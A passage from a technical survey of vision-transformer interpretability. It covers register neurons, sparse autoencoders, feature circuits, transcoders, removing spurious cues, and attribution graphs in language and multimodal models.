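Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score each component on every feature, such as "color" or "location", instead of giving it one role. The score measures how closely the component's contribution follows the whole image vector on that feature. Many components scored well on the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded weakly to every feature, but combinations of them could represent a feature well.

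Removing ten components linked to location but not to birds improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for all six models tested. The gain ranged from 1 point for DINOv2, which was already at 96.7%, to 24 points for CLIP. The paper reports no comparison with removing random components. Like the earlier work on CLIP's heads, this method covers only direct contributions.

### Backup among units

Ablating one neuron at a time understates its importance if other neurons can perform the same function, just as occlusion understates the importance of patches that can replace each other.

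Even without a duplicate neuron, layer normalization can make the logit fall by less than a neuron's direct effect when that neuron is removed. Suppose one neuron contributes 4 to the sum before the final normalization, everything else contributes 6, and the divisor $\sigma$ is 2. The logit is 10/2 = 5, of which the neuron's direct effect is 2. If removing the neuron reduces $\sigma$ to 1.5, the logit becomes 6/1.5 = 4, so it falls by only 1.

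Gandelsman and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in CLIP. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced all activations in layer 9 with their averages and let later layers respond, but 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for missing ones. That is plausible, but the second experiment also creates a combination of contributions that never occurs in the working network, which could lower accuracy too.

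Whole layers can also be redundant. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced layers' direct contributions with averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy dropped to zero after a few layers. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it declined slowly and reached zero only after they had replaced the contributions of more than half of the layers. Replacing those of the last four layers in MaxViT reduced accuracy very little. These results suggest that ImageNet training spreads useful information over many layers, but the models also differ in size and training data.

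A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter. Ablating neurons in groups would help, but ViT-B/16 has about 679 million pairs alone, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to test.

### High-norm background tokens

An oddity in attention maps led researchers to one group of neurons. In many ViTs, the class token attends strongly to a few scattered patches of plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the token vectors for these patches are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch-token vectors were longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100.

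The long vectors appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbors. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and only after about a third of training. The three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them, as did OpenCLIP and DeiT-III even at base size. The original DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause them.

To find out what these tokens contain, they trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the long ones. Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. But they were much better for recognizing the type of aircraft in an image, with 79.1% accuracy against 17.1% for ordinary tokens. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

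Darcet and colleagues infer that the model discards the content of uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained the model from scratch with extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the long patch tokens disappeared from the output. They also tested a method that uses a model's internal features to find objects without labels. With registers, it located 55.4% of objects on one dataset using DINOv2, up from 35.3%, but 37.1% using OpenCLIP, down from 38.8%.

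### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that create the long vectors. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the vectors appear right after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token then attends strongly to them. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer had consistently high activations at these positions. The same happens at layer 17 of DINOv2-L/14, with fewer than 25 neurons.

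To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the positions of long tokens in many images and selected the neurons with the highest averages, ten for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2. To test whether these register neurons determine where the long vectors appear, they copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch they chose and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The long vector and the class token's attention moved to that patch, and they could also arrange several long vectors in the shape of a heart.

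Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even with their activations raised to the register neurons' high levels, so the register neurons' output vectors must matter. Several of these vectors have unusually large entries in the same few dimensions, a pattern random neurons lack.

Moving the activations to an extra token outside the image gives an existing model a register without retraining. In OpenCLIP, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%, and the overlap between attention maps and object outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The object-finding method's score barely changed in OpenCLIP, but in DINOv2 it rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers.

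Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activations, lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. This drop alone does not show that the neurons carry important evidence about the class, because accuracy returned to 71.3% when Jiang and colleagues gave each attention head one key and one value that stayed the same for every image. These constants were averaged from the added register over 1,000 images. For this task, OpenCLIP apparently needs a fixed place to direct attention but does not need whatever the long tokens store about a particular image.

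This qualifies the idea that the long tokens serve as a memory. The linear classifiers show that these tokens contain information about the whole image, but a classifier can use information that the model itself doesn't. The two results also come from different models, so DINOv2 may use the stored information even if OpenCLIP doesn't.

Labels based on top images or patches would probably describe a register neuron as a detector of plain backgrounds. Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing activations with image features can't reveal what these neurons do. MAE-B-16 might have lost 26.5 points without its neuron paths because it similarly depends on a few neurons for every image, but Wang and colleagues did not examine what the removed neurons contribute.

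Moving the long vectors can also hide part of an image from the model. CLIP tends to misclassify an object with a misleading word written on it, and such attacks succeeded on 50.5% of the images in one dataset. Placing the long vectors on the patches with the word reduced the success rate to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word with its region's average color (7.6%). The intervention changed about 0.02% of the neurons. The result suggests that a patch's content is lost once its token becomes a long vector.

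Jiang and colleagues mostly studied two models, and they did not test whether attention layers or position vectors also help create the long tokens. How common these tokens are depends partly on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the longest 2% of tokens in each model, which selects some tokens even in a model without a separate group of long ones. Trained registers remain in use in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv3's developers chose them after comparing them with attention biases and another alternative from research on language models.

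## Sparse features and circuits

Individual neurons are hard to use to explain a prediction because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and several neurons can have the same function. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Researchers also group features or other internal units into circuits, which are subsets of units and their connections meant to account for an output. In one standard ViT, circuits of features reproduce the class logit much better than circuits of raw activations. However, two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

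### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a token's vector in the residual stream. A TopK SAE, the type most studies of ViTs use, computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. The number of features is usually several times the dimension of $x$.

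Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the SAE has three features: "bill" with direction (0.8, 0.6), "sail" with direction (0.8, −0.6) and "water" with direction (0, 1). The encoder uses the same directions, $k$ is 1 and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero.

| Patch | Activation $x$ | Bill score | Sail score | Water score | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican's bill | (4, 3) | 5 | 1.4 | 3 | 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) |
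| Boat's sail | (4, −3) | 1.4 | 5 | −3 | 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4, −3) |

The first entry of $x$ is 4 for both patches, so it is polysemantic. The SAE separates the two patches because it uses both entries.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason to expect sparse methods to work in real networks. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so different concepts must share the same activations. If only a few concepts are present at a time, a method that allows only a few active features may recover them. But the training objective doesn't measure whether each feature stands for one recognizable thing, so that has to be tested.

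Many features may also go unused. Zhang trained an SAE with 32 features for each of the 768 entries of DeiT-III's class token in the last layer. The SAE explained 99% of the variance, but 86% of its features were dead (they never activated).

### 6,600 labeled features

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP and mapped the SAE's features to individual patches. Most early SAE work on ViTs covered only late layers and a few examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, released in September 2025, trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream throughout CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labels.

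A blind test first compared features with neurons. For each layer, raters saw 640 displays of top images and patches without knowing whether each showed a feature or a neuron. They scored each unit 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be and 0 if it was not. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features clearly higher than neurons in every layer. Middle layers scored lowest, partly because their features often stood for abstract things such as a vanishing point or the gap between two objects.

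The "neurons" in this comparison are apparently single entries of the residual stream, since the SAEs and circuits both work on that stream. Training does little to align such an entry with one concept, as is also true of the entries of keys and queries, so MLP neurons might have done better.

The researchers then labeled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. Features in the early layers mostly respond to colors and lines, and those in the later layers mostly respond to objects. Some early features depend on the patch grid. For example, one responds to L-shaped corners only when the whole corner lies within a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many animals.

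Two groups of features have a role that can be measured without relying on labels. To study curve detectors, the researchers drew synthetic curves at every angle and recorded each feature's highest activation. Each detector responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. Position detectors respond to a place in the image, whatever it contains. The researchers found them by calculating how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

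$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at patch $p$, $r$ is its overall frequency, and $T$ is the number of patches. A feature that is always active in the top half of the image and never in the bottom half scores log 2, or 0.69, while one that is equally frequent everywhere scores 0. Features scoring above 0.05 counted as position detectors, and together they covered the whole grid.

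### Estimating connections by attribution patching

The residual replacement model connects these features into a graph. Each node is a feature in one layer, and each edge leads to a feature in the next. Measuring an edge directly would mean changing the earlier feature and rerunning the network, which is too slow for millions of pairs. Attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients instead:

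$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

$u$ is the earlier feature's activation, $u'$ is its median over the dataset, and $d$ is the later feature's activation. The output $m$ is the class logit minus the average logit of all classes.

Suppose a "long bill" feature has an activation of 3 and a median activation of 0. Each unit of "long bill" adds 0.5 to a "pelican head" feature in the next layer, and each unit of "pelican head" adds 0.4 to $m$. The estimated importance of the edge between the two features is 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6. This estimate assumes that both rates stay constant as the "long bill" activation falls to its median, so saturation can make it wrong, as it does for gradient heatmaps.

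The search for a circuit starts at the output:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features most important to the class.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keep the $k$ features with the highest sums.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Older searches ranked a feature by its total effect on the output, while this one ranks it by the effect that passes through features already in the circuit. Suppose feature A contributes 1.0 to the logit, but only 0.1 of that passes through those features, while feature B contributes 0.6, all of it through them. This search picks B, although the older ones would have picked A.

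The method averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the gradient computation about 200 times faster. Finding the circuit for one image then takes a few seconds. The gradients are computed with LibraGrad's corrections.

In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruits in layer 8, and in layer 9 a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combines color and shape. A circuit's output can also be a feature instead of a class. For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the circuit leads from color contrasts to lines, then to simpler curves and finally to the feature. Researchers had earlier found a similar sequence in a convolutional network.

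### What 94.1% faithfulness means

To test a circuit $C$, the researchers keep its features and set all others to their medians. Its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ is the graph with every feature at its median. If the output is 10 for the full graph, 2 for the empty one and 8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

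The result depends on how many features the circuit keeps, so the researchers measured it at eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, and computed the area under the curve. They capped values at 1. The table gives these areas as percentages for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, random choice | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, standard gradients | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
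| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, random choice | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, standard gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The 94.1% figure therefore summarizes results across circuits of all sizes. The Granny Smith diagram keeps only three features per layer, and the table doesn't show how much of the logit those would preserve. Comparing 61.4% with 94.1% is fair in one respect, since both figures use corrected gradients. With standard gradients, the search for neurons did hardly better than choosing them at random.

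Averaging over tokens discards location. A bill in the top left corner gives a node the same value as one in the bottom right, and the graph cannot show what passes between the class token and a particular patch. An edge also combines everything that happens between two layers. If "round shape" feeds into "round fruit", we can't tell whether attention brought the shape from another patch, the MLP computed something new, or the residual stream carried a similar direction forward.

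The graph also has a node in each layer for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers chose SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, but the missing part can matter. A circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects includes one of these error nodes, and nobody knows what it represents.

### Transcoders that imitate the MLPs

A cross-layer transcoder describes the MLPs' computation more directly. It reads the input to each MLP, turns it into sparse features, and uses the features from that layer and all earlier ones to predict the MLP's output:

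$$z^{\ell} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

The function $\phi$ keeps only a few features active. The decoder matrices are the same for every image, so they show which later MLP outputs a feature can affect, without averaging over many images.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained transcoders on two CLIP models. In most settings, the transcoders explained between 89% and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs. In ViT-B/32, they imitated the first layers and the last layer well, but explained variance fell to about 86% around layers 7 to 9. When transcoders replace several MLPs in a row, errors from earlier ones carry into the inputs of later ones. Replacement preserved classification accuracy best in later layers, or when it affected only the class token.

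In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (September 2026) used transcoders to build circuits for whole classes. They multiplied the learned weight between two features by how often the two are active together, because features that rarely occur in the same image can also have large weights between them. The resulting graph therefore depends on data, although they describe it as independent of the input. Replacing a class's ten most important features with their averages lowered mean accuracy on 50 classes from 60% to 22% in CLIP, from 70% to 44% in a ViT trained on labels, and from 76% to 62% in DINO. Replacing random features changed mean accuracy by at most 6 points.

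In circuits for classes, transcoder features were also more faithful than SAE features, by an average of 24.4% on CLIP. But transcoders approximate only the MLPs, so the circuits reflect attention only indirectly.

### Circuits made of connections

A feature circuit shows which concepts matter, but not which attention heads or MLPs pass them on. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) treats heads and MLPs as nodes and looks for the connections between them that the model needs to predict a class. Its method, Vi-CD, pairs each photograph with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. Going through the connections one by one, it replaces each connection's value with the one from the edited copy, and permanently removes the connection if the class logit hardly changes.

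On ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method, which estimates importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy only on images of the target class, so a circuit that labeled every photograph "pelican" could also score well. Related classes had similar circuits, though. The Pembroke corgi circuit shared far more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver circuit.

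The edited copies keep their backgrounds, so connections that carry only background information look unimportant. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for recognizing objects. But it means Vi-CD would probably miss a pelican classifier's reliance on water.

They used the same approach to protect CLIP against misleading words written on images, known as typographic attacks. Comparing images with and without the word gave them a circuit for the attack and, for each component and patch, a direction $v$ along which the word changes the activation $h$. They then removed that direction wherever it was present:

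$$h' = h - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. When the word appeared in a border around the image, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. The circuits came from 13 attack words, and other words might need new circuits.

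### Removing weights does not simplify the network

Simplifying the network itself might also produce smaller circuits. After research on small language models found that networks with few nonzero weights had compact circuits, Zhang tested the idea on DeiT-III in March 2026, removing between 10% and 90% of the weights and then briefly retraining the network. To find a circuit for each of 100 classes, Zhang learned an on/off switch for every node, penalizing each one left on. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average value.

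| Weights removed (%) | Nodes in the circuit (%) | Connections in the circuit (%) | Circuit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 89.1 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 92.3 |
| 50 | 37.8 | 19.9 | 90.8 |
| 70 | 41.6 | 12.9 | 89.6 |

With 70% of the weights removed, circuits had 2.5 times fewer connections than in the original model. But only 30% of the network's connections remained, so the circuit used about 43% of the surviving connections, a larger share than in the original model. It also needed more nodes, which Zhang interprets as the computation spreading over more units. Retraining may explain part of this increase, because the share of nodes in the circuit already rose from 29.0% to 36.4% when only 10% of the weights were removed.

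Pruning did not make neurons or SAE features consistently more specific to a class. Light pruning improved heatmaps slightly, with an insertion score of 0.714 after 30% of the weights were removed, but the score fell to 0.663 at 70%. Zhang pruned the model after training, so a ViT trained with few weights from the start might behave differently.

### Finding and removing spurious cues

The most common practical use of these methods is to find cues that a model should not rely on. Freight cars in ImageNet, for example, often have graffiti on them. In the residual replacement model's circuit for one photograph of a freight car, the final "freight car" feature draws on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers examined seven classes known to have such cues and switched off one feature for each, such as the bird-feeder feature for hummingbirds and the eucalyptus feature for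 koalas.

They then measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the cue. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyzes all the training images of each class reached 0.917. The researchers chose the features by hand and knew in advance which cues to look for.

Chen and colleagues tried to find such cues automatically by searching for features that have a strong learned connection to a class but rarely appear with it in a broad mix of images. For freight cars and hummingbirds, the search found graffiti and bird feeders, which earlier work had already identified. These two known examples don't show how many false alarms the search would produce on other classes.

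They also tested feature removal on Waterbirds, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and a linear classifier. They built one circuit from images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They then replaced every feature that appeared in only one circuit with its average. The features shared by both circuits should represent the birds.

| Intervention | Landbirds on land (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) |
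|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 48 |
| Random active features | 100 | 22 |
| SAE features | 99 | 53 |
| SpLiCE, which edits only the final image vector | 97 | 60 |
| Transcoder features | 95 | 71 |

The random control is useful because removing arbitrary features made the problem worse. But the table leaves out birds on water. An intervention that pushed all predictions towards "waterbird" would also improve the last column, and it would lower accuracy for landbirds on water.

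*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViSAE, a toolbox released in June that obtained larger gains with SAEs. ViSAE trains the SAEs on 64,000 images chosen to cover a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts, from colors and edges to objects and actions, and uses CLIP to match each feature with a concept. To trace a connection, it sets a concept to zero, decodes the changed activations, runs the next layer and measures how much each concept in that layer falls. This measures the effect of an intervention directly instead of estimating it from gradients.

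In one example, CLIP classified a waterbird on land as a landbird with 54% confidence. Its strongest concepts were "bird" at 7.09, "water" at 3.90, "tree" at 2.53 and "rock" at 2.46. Setting "tree" and "rock" to zero changed the prediction to waterbird with 89% confidence, while raising both to 5 increased confidence in landbird to 94%. *Inside the Visual Mind* reports a 48.2% improvement in worst-group accuracy across the dataset. Chen and colleagues' later comparison doesn't include ViSAE, although the two projects share three authors. Ordinary SAE features gained only 5 points in that comparison, so the training images and how features are chosen may matter as much as the SAE itself.

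### Features that change between training runs

If features were the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Researchers check this by comparing the features' directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as a pair if their cosine similarity is above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older type did.

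SAE features can also be unstable in vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) tested five methods on four vision models and found that small changes in the training data could greatly change an SAE's features. It proposed requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and features were more stable with this constraint. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes this remedy, attributing the extra stability to the SAEs having started training from the same initial weights.

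Shared initial weights may also explain an unusually good result for PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between features with the same number in two training runs. There is no reason to expect SAEs that start from independent random weights to number their features alike, so the result is probably weak evidence about what independent runs would find.

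Feature stability also depends on how many features are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defense based on language models. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable one had little effect. Unstable features could also reflect a structure that every run finds but divides up differently. For example, if a model represents a curve's angle in a plane of its activation space, one SAE might choose the horizontal and vertical directions in that plane and another the two diagonals. No feature in the first would match one in the second, although both describe the same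 plane.

Features with similar directions may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests on DINOv2 whether removing a feature changes the output in the same way as removing its match from another run. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so matches in middle layers call for more caution.

The experiments on spurious cues remain valid despite this instability. If removing a graffiti feature makes the model rely less on graffiti, that is a fact about the model, even if another SAE would have split graffiti into three features. However, the instability does mean that a circuit diagram is one of several possible descriptions of the model.

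### Labels without a correct answer

People produced the 6,600 labels and cross-checked one another's work, but they could still miss subtle concepts or see patterns that weren't there. ViSAE's automatic labels avoid individual judgment but depend on CLIP's associations, as CLIP-Dissect's do. Neither kind can be checked against known answers, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that SAEs on complex images still lack tests with known concepts. Tools were also scarce for a long time, and *Prisma* (2025) partly attributes the field's lag behind language-model research to this scarcity. Its open-source library gives researchers access to the activations of more than 75 vision models.

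### Same output, different computation

A circuit can reproduce a model's logit without computing it the way the model does. For example, if either of two groups of units is enough to recognize a pelican, a search that keeps only one group finds a faithful circuit, even though the intact model uses both.

Vi-CD's results suggest that this happens in practice. Circuits found for the same class from different image samples had a ratio of shared to combined connections of 0.6 to 0.8. For two circuits of 100 connections each, a ratio of 0.67 means 20 in each are missing from the other. Żukowska and colleagues attribute these differences to redundancy in the model and suggest treating the result as a range of plausible circuits.

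The residual replacement study also tested the links inside its circuits by removing the selected features in one layer and measuring how much the activation of the selected features in later layers fell. On ViT, it fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. An earlier method, which follows connections between layers without considering the final output, did slightly better at 57.2%, but its faithfulness was 56.3%, compared with 94.1% for the study's circuits. The circuits that are most faithful to the output can therefore differ from those that best capture the internal steps.

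## The same methods in large language and multimodal models

Researchers now apply many methods from language-model research to ViTs, including knowledge attribution, the logit lens and cross-layer transcoders. Ideas have also moved from vision models to language models. Relevance propagation began with image classifiers, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) credits earlier work on vision models with finding circuits of neurons that seemed to represent visual concepts. But a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other, because their inputs, outputs and classifier heads differ.

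### Patches and words

Removing one word at a time from a text is often more informative than removing one patch at a time from an image, because the remaining words often can't substitute for the missing one. Neighboring patches of a lake look much alike, so a ViT can lose many of them and still predict "pelican". Ameisen and colleagues gave a small language model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Only the word "Digital" indicates that the acronym needs a D. However, a text with a missing word can be as unnatural as an image with a hole.

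A ViT classifier also produces only one set of logits per image, while a language model produces a new set for every token it writes, and each token depends on those before it. An explanation of a 200-token answer therefore has to cover 200 predictions or combine them. The cause of a word can also occur well before the word itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing them there affected the final word, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

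Decoding is better justified in language models because training applies the head at every position to predict the next token, whereas a ViT's head usually reads only the class token. Schaffer and colleagues point to this difference when they warn against assuming that decoded patch tokens are meaningful. Even in a language model, the head's output at the word "Dallas" is a prediction of the next word, not a description of Dallas. Multimodal models, which feed image tokens into a language model, are an intermediate case. If their training scores only the text, it never trains the head to decode the image tokens.

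### Attribution graphs step by step

An attribution graph shows which features led a language model to one particular output token, and how they affected one another. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, build one as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs with sparse features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, then hold its attention weights and normalization divisors constant. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add the difference as an error node.
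3. Compute the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behavior explained by 20%.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

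After the second step, the features affect one another linearly. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its edge to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads, excluding routes through other features. The target is active only if its total input $h_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 4 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from an error node. Its input is 5, so it is active. Without "Texas", its input would be 1 and it would be inactive.

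The error nodes make the graph's output identical to the model's for that prompt, but they have no interpretation. Without them, the match is much less accurate. On an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. This test excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut around this two-step route.

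They then intervened in the model itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. But the suppression experiments set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is stronger than ablation, so the size of an effect doesn't show how much the features contribute in normal use. Some of the other checks are also weaker than they look, because the interventions hold a range of layers fixed, and within that range the direct effects on other features match the graph by construction. Lindsey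 and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

As in LibraGrad and conservative relevance propagation, holding attention constant leaves out the input's influence on where the model attends. In the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Their interventions also keep attention fixed, so they can't reveal the missing influence.

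The ViT circuits in the residual replacement study average each feature over all tokens, while attribution graphs keep a separate node for each feature at each token, which makes it possible to trace the path from "Digital" to the D. With about a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 feature nodes before pruning. At the same density, the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 would have almost 20,000, many of them near-duplicates from similar patches. Averaging is therefore sensible for ViTs, although it loses each feature's location.

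### Relevance propagation in language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5 and on ViTs, and found it more faithful than the other methods they compared. Tests by You and colleagues on short movie reviews showed that this advantage does not hold for all text.

Relevance propagation has since been used to help decode the intermediate layers of language models. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts represented at these layers. Unlike the logit lens, it partly accounts for what later layers do, using gradients averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which computes these gradients with the rules of relevance propagation and discards groups of activations that give poor readouts. In their tests, it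 found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

A similar lens might help with ViTs whose decoded patch maps are inverted, because an average gradient would include the effects of the later attention heads that decoding skips. The average is the same for every image, so it could still be wrong for an image that the later heads process unusually.

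### HONES and the neurons of multimodal models

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) looked for the neurons needed for four tasks in two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it, and matching it to a text. Both models combine a visual encoder with a language model. The method, HONES, scores neurons in the language model at the last input token.

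HONES first finds the attention heads that matter for a task, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads and measuring how far performance falls. It then measures what each neuron adds to the correct answer $y$, with and without each important head:

$$c_i = a_i\,(o_i\cdot u_y), \qquad I_i = \sum_h w_h\,\text{mean}\big[(c_i - c_i^{(h)})^+\big]$$

Here $a_i$ and $o_i$ are the neuron's activation and output vector, $u_y$ is the head's readout direction for the answer, $c_i^{(h)}$ is the contribution with head $h$ replaced, and $w_h$ is head $h$'s share of the total importance. For a caption, $u_y$ is an average over the words, with rare words weighted more heavily. This reduces the whole sentence to one direction but discards the word order.

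If a neuron adds 0.9 to the answer "red", but only 0.3 when an important head is replaced, its score for that head is 0.6. Another neuron that adds 1.5 in both cases scores zero, although the answer may depend on it more. HONES therefore scores neurons by how much their contribution to the answer depends on the important heads, not by the size of the contribution itself.

Wang and colleagues used 7,000 images to select neurons and 3,000 others to test them. The table shows how much performance fell, as a percentage of its original value, after they switched off the top 1% of neurons.

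| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA, questions | LLaVA, four-task average | Qwen, questions | Qwen, four-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3 | 18.4 | 36.5 | 21.9 |
| HONES with random heads | 9.7 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| HONES without heads | 10.2 | 5.3 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
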